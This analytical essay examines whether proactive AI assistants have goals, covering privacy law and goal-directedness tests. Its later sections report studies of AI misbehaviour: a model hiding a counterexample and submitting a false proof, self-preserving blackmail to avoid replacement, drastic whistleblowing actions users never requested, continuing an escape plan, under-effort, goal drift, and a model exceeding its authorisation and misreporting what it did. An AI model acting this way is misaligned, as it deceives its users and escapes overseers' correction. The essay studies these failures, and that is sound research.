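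A suggestion can reveal the inference behind it even when it leaves out the inferred fact. If a consultant is sharing her screen with a client when her assistant displays "questions for your fertility appointment", the client learns something the consultant may not have told her family. A chatbot could give her the same questions, but she would have chosen when to ask for them.

Unrequested work can also harm strangers. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used charting program, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking his character and motives. At first nobody knew who ran the agent or whether that person had asked for the article, so Shambaugh had no one to hold responsible. An approval step protects both the user and people outside the conversation, because it makes someone answerable for what the agent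 sends.

### Purpose and consent in data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and any consent they rely on must be specific and informed. Proactive assistants are hard to fit to these rules because their appeal is that they find needs nobody specified. "To warn you when travel clashes with meetings" is a specific purpose, but "to help with anything you might need" would cover almost any use of a mailbox.

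Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations might define an agent's purposes too broadly to allow for open-ended tasks. It also warned that agents might process more personal information than a task needs, or infer sensitive information without anyone intending it. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data. The report is early thinking rather than formal guidance, so it leaves open how specific a purpose has to be.

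The consultant's consent cannot cover her client. If the assistant reads the client's emails to work out when he is free, the company that provides it needs another legal basis for using his data. The European rules exempt purely personal or household activity, but this exemption does not cover a consultant's business correspondence or the company. The rules also give extra protection to information about health, religion and sexual orientation, for which a company usually needs explicit consent. It may not be clear that an assistant will infer such information until it has already done so.

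## Does acting on a user model mean the assistant has goals?

Acting on a user model isn't enough to show that an assistant has goals. Some assistants bring up a problem that nobody asked about and then do nothing more, whatever happens. Others act only when given an order, but then work on it for days and find a way around each obstacle. It is harder to decide whether an assistant has goals when it pursues ends persistently but takes all of them from its user. People who agree about what such an assistant does can still disagree about whether it has goals, because they differ over what makes an end the assistant's own.

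### Three questions about initiative

Suppose the consultant's assistant notices on Monday that Thursday's call overlaps with her flight, and drafts a message to the client. It is natural to say that the assistant "took the initiative", but the phrase runs together three questions:

1. What started the action? The assistant judged that there was a need, during a run that a timer had started.
2. Where did the end come from? The draft is meant to let her keep both the client and the flight, an end that the assistant inferred from her emails and calendar.
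3. Is the system organised to reach that end? That depends on what it does if the client turns down Friday. One assistant would look for another slot, while another would do nothing, because its work ended with the draft.

What starts an action, whose goal it serves and how persistently the system pursues that goal can vary independently. If a consultant asks an agent to sell her car, her request both starts the work and sets the goal. The agent may still pursue that goal persistently, writing adverts, answering buyers and lowering the price if nobody calls. If her assistant offers her a hotel room to earn its maker a commission, the assistant's own judgment starts the action, but the goal is the company's. A calendar reminder is started by a clock and serves a goal she set, but it doesn't try another way to reach her if her phone is off.

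A *derived goal* is one that a system pursues because it attributes that goal, or a further goal that this one serves, to someone else. A *final goal* is one that a system pursues as an end in itself. When the assistant searches Friday for free slots, its goal is derived. It needs a slot to move the call, and it is moving the call because it infers that the consultant wants to keep her client.

### Swapping the user model

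The case that the assistant has no goals of its own can start from an experiment that replaces the consultant's user model with another person's and keeps the program, the calendar and the booking the same. The consultant has often moved calls but never a flight, so with her model the assistant drafts a message to the client. A salesman has changed his flight whenever a deal was close, so with his model the assistant looks up later departures. A manager passes clashing calls to her deputy, so with her model the assistant writes the deputy a handover note.

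The assistant's goals changed with each swap, although nobody altered the program. If catching the 2:30 flight had been the assistant's own goal, it would have tried to keep the salesman on that flight too. On this view, the goals belong to the three people and the assistant only acts on them, much as an interpreter can translate opinions she doesn't hold. This view also fits Drexler's description of AI services that perform bounded tasks for purposes people set.

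The first edition of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024) says that the assistant's objectives "derive from the goals of different stakeholders". The October 2025 edition calls the assistant "fundamentally a tool", and a section headed "No other objectives" rules out objectives beyond those its instructions entail. OpenAI's post *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that the company does not want its models to autonomously pursue even its own goal of benefiting humanity. The post also describes the "No other objectives" section as OpenAI's commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

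This rule is easy to apply when the user has made a request. An inferred need isn't an instruction, so a proactive assistant can follow the rule only if some broader instruction entails the work. A warning about Thursday meets that condition if the consultant has told the assistant to look out for problems with her travel. It is less clear which instruction the warning would follow from if she has only linked her calendar.

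The rule also describes what OpenAI intends, which may differ from what a trained model pursues. The 2025 edition lists "misaligned goals" among the risks it is meant to reduce. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and it deletes all her files. An assistant can also get a wrong objective from prompt injection or from training that doesn't produce the aims its makers wanted.

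*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) gives a mathematical form to the idea that a machine can take its goals from a person. In what is now called an assistance game, a person and a machine both act, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the person's preferences. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) explains that only the person knows those preferences, so the machine has to learn them as the two interact. Both gain when the person shows the machine what she wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, says the best solution may therefore involve active teaching by the person and active learning by the machine. In the larger games that Malik and colleagues solved, the person did behave like a teacher, and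 the machine achieved more for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

The machine in an assistance game starts with no preference between moving a call and moving a flight, and it shares one reward with the person it helps. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) applied their method for finding agents to one of these games. Because of the shared reward, the method assigned all the person's and the machine's decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues treat this result as an error, since there are two decision-makers, but it suggests that a perfect assistant's goals would be hard to distinguish from its user's.

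### What survives every swap

A human secretary's goals are derived from someone else's too. When she moves a call for her employer, she remembers the task overnight, tries the client's mobile if his office doesn't answer, and is relieved when it is done. Next year she may do the same for an employer with different priorities. We would still say that she has goals. The swap test shows where an assistant's goals come from, but an assistant can hold a goal that came from someone else.

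OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also likens its models to a human assistant, a "high-integrity" one who helps people make their own decisions and doesn't steer them with an agenda. Such a person still has goals while she works on a matter, even though she has no agenda of her own in it.

The assistant also has to supply some things that it cannot infer from the user. The consultant may want to keep the client, catch her flight, avoid paying for a new ticket and be home for dinner on Friday. Her records may show that she wants all four but not which she would give up. The assistant still has to rank them, and if she has never expressed a ranking, it must get one from somewhere else.

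A larger version of the swap test can detect this. If the assistant puts work first for all twenty people whose records leave open whether work or family comes first, the priority came from its maker or its training. Claude Duet similarly is reported to treat personal errands as less urgent than work. OpenAI's root-level rules also stay the same in every swap, because no user can override them. Most of these rules are prohibitions, so they limit how an assistant pursues its goals more than they give it new ones.

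An assistant that keeps working on something over several days is more like a secretary, although it is harder to say what persists. The program stores notes and plans, so Tuesday's run can continue what Monday's began. A sceptic can say that nothing is pursuing a goal between runs, when the language model is idle, but a secretary doesn't pursue her employer's goals while she is asleep either.

Kenton and colleagues give an example of how examining a system's parts one at a time can be misleading. In a common design for learning systems, an "actor" picks whichever action a "critic" rates most highly, and the critic is trained only to make its ratings match the rewards that follow. Together, the two steer the world towards higher rewards, but an analyst who treats the critic as the sole decision-maker will conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the world. In the same way, a model,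 a timer and a file of notes may together pursue a goal that none of them would pursue alone.

The aim of serving whoever the user model describes also stays constant across the consultant, the salesman and the manager. An assistant with this aim has a reason to keep its access, because it cannot help the consultant next month if she has disconnected her mailbox. Kenton and colleagues mention that an agent may acquire resources and preserve itself as means to its other goals, whatever those are. The assistant also has a reason to win her approval, since it can't send her messages without it. But these reasons apply only to a system that takes such distant effects into account. An assistant that plans no further than Thursday has no reason to protect next month's access, and only experiments can show how far ahead current models plan.

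An assistant that seeks approval can also end up changing the user. Kenton and colleagues analyse a recommendation system that is rewarded for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts. Earlier researchers had argued that this was safer than rewarding actual clicks, because the system would have no incentive to change readers' opinions. Kenton and colleagues found that this depends on where the model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how recommendations sway readers also changes the predicted clicks, so training produces different recommendations. By their definition, the system is influencing readers in a goal-directed way. An assistant that learns from which suggestions its user accepts could influence her in the same way, so its goals may come from a model of her that it helped to shape.

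A constant aim isn't enough to show that the assistant has goals. A pocket calculator answers whatever sum anyone types, but it would be odd to conclude that it has the goal of serving people who do arithmetic. If the assistant has goals and the calculator doesn't, the difference must be in how each behaves when circumstances change.

### Three tests for goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as having goals and beliefs when this helps us predict what it will do. He called this the *intentional stance*, and it doesn't require finding anything inside the system that looks like a goal. If assuming that her assistant is trying to resolve the clash helps the consultant predict what it will do after the client says no, and she has no simpler way to predict this, she is justified in saying that it has that goal.

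Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if it learned that its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because its size wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

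Under this definition, a thermostat counts as an agent only together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by trial and error, because the policy is fixed once training is over and would pursue something else only after retraining.

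It is unclear how this definition applies to an assistant built on a language model. The model's training has also ended, but the assistant can read about changes in the world. If the client's automatic reply says that he now deals with scheduling only by phone, the assistant might drop its email draft and suggest that the consultant call him. This could count as a new policy, or as the old policy applied to new information. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) criticise the definition for this kind of ambiguity. They show that a mouse looking for cheese counts as an agent in one diagram of the situation but not in an equivalent diagram.

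MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number. They start from a *utility function*, which assigns a value to each outcome, and calculate how well it predicts the system's choices. They don't assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. For each level of success, they construct the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal itself. They then take the level that best predicts the system's real choices and compare it with blind guessing. For a single choice:

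*score* = average log-probability of the actual choices under the best prediction − log(1 / *number of options*)

In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19, and if it moves at random, it scores 0.

The measure helps settle part of the argument about swaps. Suppose half of an assistant's users would rather move a clashing call and half would rather change the flight, and the assistant always does what the user model indicates. A utility function that values only moved calls predicts the assistant's choices no better than chance, so the score is 0. One that values doing what the user model indicates predicts every choice, so the score is 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues argue more generally that the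 goal-directedness of systems that take instructions can be fully measured only if the instruction counts as part of the outcome. The two sides were therefore describing the same behaviour. The assistant does not have a constant goal of moving calls across users, but it is as goal-directed as possible towards doing what the user model indicates.

A high score doesn't mean the assistant is helpful. An assistant that always did the opposite of what the user model indicated would also score 0.69, because its choices would be just as predictable from the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative score, but they keep the simpler version.

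The table applies the three tests to a timed script, a daily-briefing writer and a persistent agent. At seven each morning, the script sends the consultant the same general reminder to check her calendar. The briefing writer is a language model that reads her mail and calendar once a day, writes a page and stops. The persistent agent keeps notes, sees the results of its actions and continues until it has resolved the clash. The answers are expectations based on these designs, not measurements. The scores are based on the assumptions that half the mornings have a clash and that the briefing writer and the agent choose correctly between two options 80% of the time.

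| Test | Timed script | Daily-briefing writer | Persistent agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett: does attributing a goal help to predict what it does? | No, because the clock predicts everything | A little: "keep her informed" predicts which items it will pick, but nothing after that | Yes: "resolve the clash" predicts that it will offer Monday if the client refuses Friday |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | No, although its programmer might rewrite it | Perhaps, if someone told it that she reads only the first three lines | Probably, since it would notice that its emails were bouncing |
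| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a utility function predict its choices? | 0 for "warn her when there is a clash, and only then" | 0.19 for each choice to report a clash or leave it out | About 1.9 over ten separate choices |

The agent's total is higher because it makes more choices, and each choice adds evidence. Its individual choices are no more goal-directed than the briefing writer's. Goal-directedness is a matter of degree on this measure, so the measure doesn't set a threshold at which a system begins to have goals.

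Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it, since a lot of aimless behaviour would reach it too. MacDermott and colleagues tried their measure on a simulated grid in which a player has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The best possible play scored 37.8 when one square counted as the goal and 18.9 when four squares did. Similarly, if the consultant's clients usually notice clashes and suggest new times themselves, the disappearance of a clash is weak evidence that her assistant was trying to resolve it.

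The measure has other weaknesses. It covers only the conditions under which someone has observed the system, so it may miss a goal that would appear under others. It can also give a low score because nobody thought to measure the outcome the system pursues. For example, an observer who recorded only whether clashes were resolved would not discover that an assistant was also trying to keep its access. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a system could eventually avoid both problems, but they say the methods for doing so are still at an early stage.

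### Doesn't everything maximise something?

One objection to tests based on utility functions is that even the timed script could pass them. It behaves exactly as if it valued sending a message at seven o'clock above all else, and it succeeds at this every day, so perhaps it has a goal.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the general point in 2018 that maximising a utility function doesn't show that a system is goal-directed. He was replying to coherence arguments, which hold that an agent should act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, because otherwise it will make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards. Some people had concluded from these arguments that advanced AI would pursue goals. But AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is consistent with maximising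 utility, because there could always be a utility function that ranks that history above every other. This holds even for behaviour that isn't goal-directed.

Shah's argument shows that we can't conclude the script has a goal just because a utility function fits its behaviour. The same would apply to a proactive assistant. But the argument doesn't show that nothing has goals, or that utility functions are useless for finding them. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

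The tests avoid the problem in different ways. MacDermott and colleagues can exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes that a utility function may value. The script then gets no credit for sending a message at seven, only for what the message brings about. They also mention the alternative of penalising complicated utility functions, which would rule out those that merely list everything a system did. Kenton and colleagues require a system to adapt when the effects of its actions change. The rock in the pipe perfectly fits a utility function for blocking water but fails this requirement.

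On Dennett's view, a utility function shows that a system has a goal only if it predicts what the system will do in new situations. Suppose an observer watches the consultant's assistant from Monday to Wednesday. A utility function that values exactly what it did on those days tells her nothing about Thursday, but with the rule "resolve clashes in the way the user model suggests", she can predict how it will handle a new clash.

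Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about how much coherence arguments imply. She defines goal-directed behaviour as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". By that definition, the script doesn't have the goal of getting the consultant to her flight, because it sends its reminder whether or not this helps. Grace also points out that the dispute isn't only about words. If a definition of goal-directedness fits every possible behaviour, it fits harmless behaviour too, so the fact that an assistant meets it is no reason to expect danger.

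### Initiative without goals, and goals without initiative

A system can have goals without taking any initiative. A chess program moves only when someone starts a game and takes a turn, but it changes its plan whenever its opponent does something unexpected, and an ordinary player can best predict its moves by assuming it is trying to win. The agent that the consultant asked to sell her car is similar. She started the work and set the goal, and the agent kept pursuing it through repeated setbacks.

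Taking the initiative isn't sufficient for having goals either. The briefing writer takes the initiative in the ordinary sense when it decides for itself that the consultant would want to know about Thursday's clash. But it writes the page once and stops. If her phone is broken and she never sees the warning, the briefing writer won't try another way to reach her, because nothing in it is organised to make sure that she knows about the clash.

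Tang and colleagues use a stricter definition of initiative, which requires a proactive system to choose its action based on beliefs about the user's objective and the likely consequences. A system that does this has something like a goal when it chooses, and Dennett might well say that it has one. But it needn't pursue that goal any further. An assistant that weighs silence against a warning, sends the warning and does nothing more has met the stricter definition in a single step.

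An assistant that takes more initiative does not necessarily hold its goals more firmly. An assistant that raises one matter a month and spends days trying to resolve it would do better on all three tests than one that raises a hundred a week and drops each after a single message, though the second would seem more proactive to its user. Making an assistant speak less often would therefore do little to limit how strongly it pursues goals. A company that wanted to limit this would achieve more by restricting how long the assistant works on each matter and how many ways around an obstacle it may try.

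### Must a goal be final, or resist correction?

By the tests above, a persistent agent has goals while it works, even if they all come from its user. People who deny this usually require that the goal be final or that the system keep the goal when someone tries to change it.

The first requirement has some appeal because derived goals seem to depend on something more basic. The secretary adopts her employer's ends partly for reasons of her own, such as earning a living. If the assistant has no such reasons, its ends may not seem to be its own. But training has given it a tendency to act on whatever the user model describes, and this tendency plays the same role as the secretary's reasons. One can call it a final goal of serving the user or a mere disposition like the calculator's, but both descriptions predict the same behavior.

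The distinction between derived and final goals does matter when the reason for a goal disappears. If the consultant cancels her trip, she no longer needs to move Thursday's call. An assistant that was moving it for her sake will stop, while one that keeps writing to the client is treating the move as a final goal, even though the goal originally came from her.

An observer can't always tell from an assistant's behaviour whether it is pursuing something as a means or as an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the choices will look at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose the assistant's choices today can affect the consultant's life next month only through whether it still has access to her mailbox. Its behaviour will then look at least as much like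 an attempt to keep that access as an attempt to help her.

To tell these aims apart, someone would have to create a situation in which they conflict. For example, the consultant could announce that she is switching to a better assistant and ask the old one to prepare a handover. If the old assistant aims for her to be well served, it has good reason to write a thorough handover, but if it aims to serve her itself or to keep its access, it has a reason to leave things out. Until then, either aim could look like loyal service, and switching the assistant to a different user wouldn't distinguish them because both would persist.

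The second requirement, that a real goal must resist correction, reflects what many people fear about AI. A system that drops its plan when told to is much less dangerous than one that doesn't, and it can seem misleading to say that both have goals. Some definitions are demanding in other ways. Kenton and colleagues cite one by Richard Ngo that requires self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility, and note that it describes a much stronger sense of agency than their own.

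Resistance is a poor test of whether a system has a goal, because it measures how firmly the system holds that goal against the people in charge of it. A good secretary who is trying to move a call stops as soon as her employer tells her to, but she did have that goal until then. It seems better to say that a persistent assistant has derived goals, and to test separately whether it gives them up when told to.

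An assistant with only derived goals won't necessarily give them up when the user objects. Suppose it is 99% sure that the consultant wants Thursday's call moved, and she tells it to leave the call alone. Suppose it also assumes that people sometimes refuse in haste, so it treats her refusal as only ten times as likely when she wants the call left alone as when she wants it moved. The odds that she wants it moved fall from 99:1 to 9.9:1, which is still a probability of 91%. With the values used earlier, moving the call without asking was the best option above 87%. Unless the calculation also counts the harm of overruling her, the assistant will move the call against her express wishes because it still thinks she wants it moved.

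The assistant makes a mistake if it treats her refusal only as evidence about her preferences. Tang and colleagues' separate record of permission would prevent this, because her "no" would withdraw the assistant's permission to move the call even if it was still sure she would be glad of the result.

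## What do AI models do when they are free to take the initiative?

If an assistant gets all its goals from its user, it should have nothing to pursue when it has no user, or when nothing in the user model calls for action. Researchers have tested this by giving language models tools and time but no task. In the largest test, most runs produced nothing. In others, models started their own projects or responded to simulated crises with drastic steps that no user had requested. Their behaviour depended heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions, and it is rarely best explained by a lasting goal of the model's own.

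Nearly all of this evidence comes from models running in simple test programs, not from consumer assistants such as Dots or Claude Duet. Those products add approval steps, outside checks and an understanding of a real person, any of which could change the results.

### Where initiative comes from

An assistant might write to the consultant's client unprompted for any of three reasons:

- It has inferred a need, because her user model shows that she always moves calls that clash with flights.
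- Training has given it a disposition, such as a tendency to tidy up anything that looks unfinished, so it would write to anybody's client.
- It is under pressure to score well, because its developers reward it whenever a clash disappears from a calendar, whether or not the user is pleased.

Replacing an assistant's model of its user with a model of someone else can show whether the assistant acted on a need it inferred about that user. But this test doesn't distinguish a disposition to act from pressure to score well, and that pressure can itself create a lasting disposition.

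Anthropic found a possible case of score pressure while training Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. It had accidentally asked the model to prove a false theorem. In its reasoning, the model found a counterexample and concluded that no proof was possible, then submitted a plausible-looking proof without mentioning this. An inferred need is a poor explanation, because nobody could want a proof of something false. But the model's reasoning also repeatedly mentioned that the user had asked for a proof, so a habit of doing whatever the user asks might explain the behavior as well as score pressure does.

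When a user's needs don't explain an action, the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, playing a role that the set-up suggests, or following a learned habit of finishing tasks. If it has its own goal, that goal should show up under many different instructions. If it is playing a role, its behaviour should change when the set-up does. A habit of finishing tasks should appear whatever the task is for, and should have little effect when there is no task.

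### Models with no task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each. The agents could store notes and send messages to a human operator, but could not act on the outside world. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final output in one cycle became its starting point in the next. All 18 runs fell into three patterns:

| Model | Carried out a project | Ran experiments on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
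|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent studied how ants find routes, designed an algorithm based on their behavior, and wrote a program to test it. The agent could not run the program, but found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent incorrectly predicted what it would do first in its next cycle.

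Inferences about a user don't explain these activities. The differences between models point to dispositions acquired in training, and Szeider attributes them mostly to the human writing that the models learned from. He ran the models with little or no randomness in their choice of words, which may have made each one look more consistent than it is. However, Grok 4 had the lowest randomness setting and still did something different each time.

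Role-play explains much of the remaining behavior. The instructions described each agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose proactively what to explore, so an agent that picked a subject and explored it was following instructions. The operator's replies also shaped the runs. When a Claude Opus 4.1 agent asked about the "win condition" of their exchange, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent built its conclusions around finite games. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session, though one might expect a system with a strong unmet goal to do so.

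*Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) gave each of ten models the files of a public service, such as a hospital planning its staffing or a city dividing up a budget. The files contained real problems, including missing data and overdue decisions. Nothing in the files changed unless the model changed it, so no new email or deadline could have prompted it to act.

In the 1,800 runs with open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want," 97% of agents read the records, but only 19% wrote anything or chose a task. In 80% of the runs, the agent wrote no file and carried on, often rereading the same files, until it ran out of turns or time. In about a third, it stated that it needed an instruction. When the researchers asked for a short summary of the files, 86% of agents produced something, although only half read the records first.

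These results are better explained by a habit of finishing tasks than by a goal of the models' own. The models did a job when they had one and otherwise mostly kept reading. A model with a strong aim of its own, good or bad, would probably have done more with 50 free turns. Attempts to test the limits of the environment made up only 0.7% of all turns, and most of these were remarks about software the agent could not load.

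Most of the models were small or old, and a newer one behaved differently. The researchers also tried the instruction "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," which is close to what a user might tell a proactive assistant. Nine of the models behaved almost the same as before, and worked on one of the real problems in 3% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced an older Claude model for this part of the study, did so in 87% of runs, but in 35% of its runs it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

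An assistant that runs for weeks has many hours in which its user needs nothing. The older models would mostly have wasted computing time then. A more active model may find a real problem, but it may also write down a wrong figure. The next day's run will then read that figure as part of the record.

### Models told to act boldly

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the test report published at the model's release, describes the clearest cases of initiative that no user wanted. Testers placed the model in simulated workplaces where its users were doing something seriously wrong, and gave it a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative" or "act boldly." It frequently took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to the police and the press.

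In one test, the model managed information for a drug company and discovered that executives planned to hide 55 serious side effects from regulators. The simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question, but the model emailed its findings to two American government offices and copied in a news organisation before the user could intervene.

The model did not infer this action from its user's wishes, since the company wanted the opposite. Role-play is a strong explanation. The model's instructions were to act on values including integrity and public welfare, and to "follow your conscience to make the right decision." In a story where a conscientious employee discovers hidden deaths, readers would expect the employee to expose them. But Anthropic saw similar, somewhat less extreme actions under subtler instructions, so role-play prompted by this wording cannot be the whole explanation.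 Training may have given the model something like an aim of preventing harm.

Researchers could try to separate these explanations by giving the model a neutral prompt and access to a trustworthy compliance officer. If the model's goal is to protect patients, it should choose whichever route protects them best and follow up if nobody answers. A single dramatic email doesn't show whether the model would follow up.

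Anthropic also used a program to search 414 simulated conversations for surprising, high-impact actions that nobody had directly prompted. It found 58 for Opus 4 (14%), compared with 36 to 45 for three other Claude models. The testers had designed many of the conversations to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. A milder form appeared in ordinary programming. When a user asked for one specific code change, Opus 4 tended to clean up the surrounding code as well, which a habit of finishing things explains better than conscience does.

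In another scenario, Opus 4 read emails showing that its company was about to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. Its instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The testers deliberately left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when, according to the emails, the replacement shared its values. When other options were open, it strongly preferred to plead its case. Anthropic found no hidden goal that was consistent across settings, though the blackmail looked like the result of a goal of staying in use, which would be worrying in an assistant that reads private mail.

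A model can take on a role from its training text without anyone intending it, so a goal it states may repeat something it read. The training text for Opus 4 included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment in which an AI system works for a fictional chicken company. An early version of the model sometimes began to reason as if it had that system's instructions, and listed the company's interests among its own goals. Further training largely removed the behaviour.

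In its later system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic describes the model as broadly well aligned, with low rates of undesirable behaviour. This is encouraging, but a low overall rate can still include an occasional drastic action, so it doesn't establish how the model would respond if told to act boldly.

A personal assistant that acted this way could do damage, because the consultant's mailbox might contain two different invoices for the same job but no record of the phone call that explained them. Anthropic warns that this kind of initiative may go wrong if the model has incomplete or misleading information, and advises users to be careful with instructions that invite it. The worst result would be an insulting draft if the assistant had to show the consultant each message before sending it, as Anthropic says Duet does.

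### How hard do models try?

A model can also be less determined than its instructions require. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal that someone has given them. This differs from measuring success, because a weak model can try hard and fail. They calculate:

*goal-directedness* = (*actual result* − *random result*) / (*result with full use of its abilities* − *random result*)

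For example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's known skills should give 17 cm, and it actually builds a 16 cm tower, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.5.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. One skill was estimating a block's height from inaccurate measurements, where repeated measurements improve the estimate. All eight models took fewer measurements when this was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort.

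The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests a stable disposition. But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops early may be following another tendency from its training, such as keeping its answers short. Everitt and colleagues point out that people make similar trade-offs to save energy. The results are from early 2025, and developers have since worked to make models more persistent.

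An assistant that does less than it could can look cautious. If it checks a consultant's calendar but not the name on a booking, it will be wrong more often, and its user won't know it could have done better.

### Do agents keep the goals they have?

An assistant that works for weeks also has to keep its goal while much other material passes through its context, the text the model reads at each step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by having four models from 2024 manage investments in a simulated stock market. In one version, the model's lasting goal was to keep carbon emissions low. It first had to pursue profit to build up the fund, then return to that goal and sell the polluting stocks.

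All the models drifted from their goal to some extent, and drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and held its goal almost perfectly after 64 rounds, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The models usually failed by doing too little. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, made its new investments in clean companies but kept many of its polluting stocks.

In a simpler version without a switch, models were shown emails and news stories that pressed them to give up their goal. Models meant to maximise profit drifted towards low emissions and those meant to cut emissions drifted towards profit, so a hidden preference for one goal would not explain both results.

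To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the early rounds with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then restored the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with gibberish, and drift increased as the gibberish accumulated. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically reliable.

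Newer models resist pressure better. In the same simulated stock market, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift over 30 rounds in models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then had each model take over from GPT-4o mini, which had already strayed from the goal. Several models kept straying. Others identified the right goal but never fully returned to it, and only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. A second simulation, set in a hospital emergency department, showed that the effect of inheriting another model's history depended strongly on the setting.

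The researchers also changed the goal in a model's instructions halfway through, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while a version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers reliably switched to the new one. A tendency to continue whatever is under way explains both this result and the finding that the same kind of model takes over bad habits from a different model's history. The standard Sonnet's behavior therefore does not by itself show that it had become attached to profit.

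Anthropic saw something similar in Claude Opus 4. The model rarely tried to copy itself out of the company's control. But when testers told it it had already escaped, and gave it notes supposedly written by its earlier self, it generally carried on with the plan. Anthropic attributes this to the model deferring too much to its user, who in this case appeared to be the model itself.

These results may be the most relevant ones for an assistant that runs for weeks, because its notes are this kind of history. Suppose the consultant told it in spring to accept every meeting while she built up her business, and now tells it to keep Fridays free. It may stop accepting new Friday calls but leave the old weekly ones in place. She would have trouble noticing, because the mistake is something the assistant failed to do. Upgrading to a better model might not help if the new model reads the old one's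 notes. A clear instruction would partly help, since Arike and colleagues found that forceful wording reduced drift under pressure. She could say, "Keep Fridays free, and cancel the weekly calls I already have."

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can make a model more persistent, but it may then persist when it should stop. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it continued a task without asking the user for permission. It also sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe and did not always report accurately what it had done.

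The same model was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness," or stopping before a task is complete. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Exceeding that scope is the opposite of the failing that Everitt and colleagues measured, and correcting one may make the other worse.

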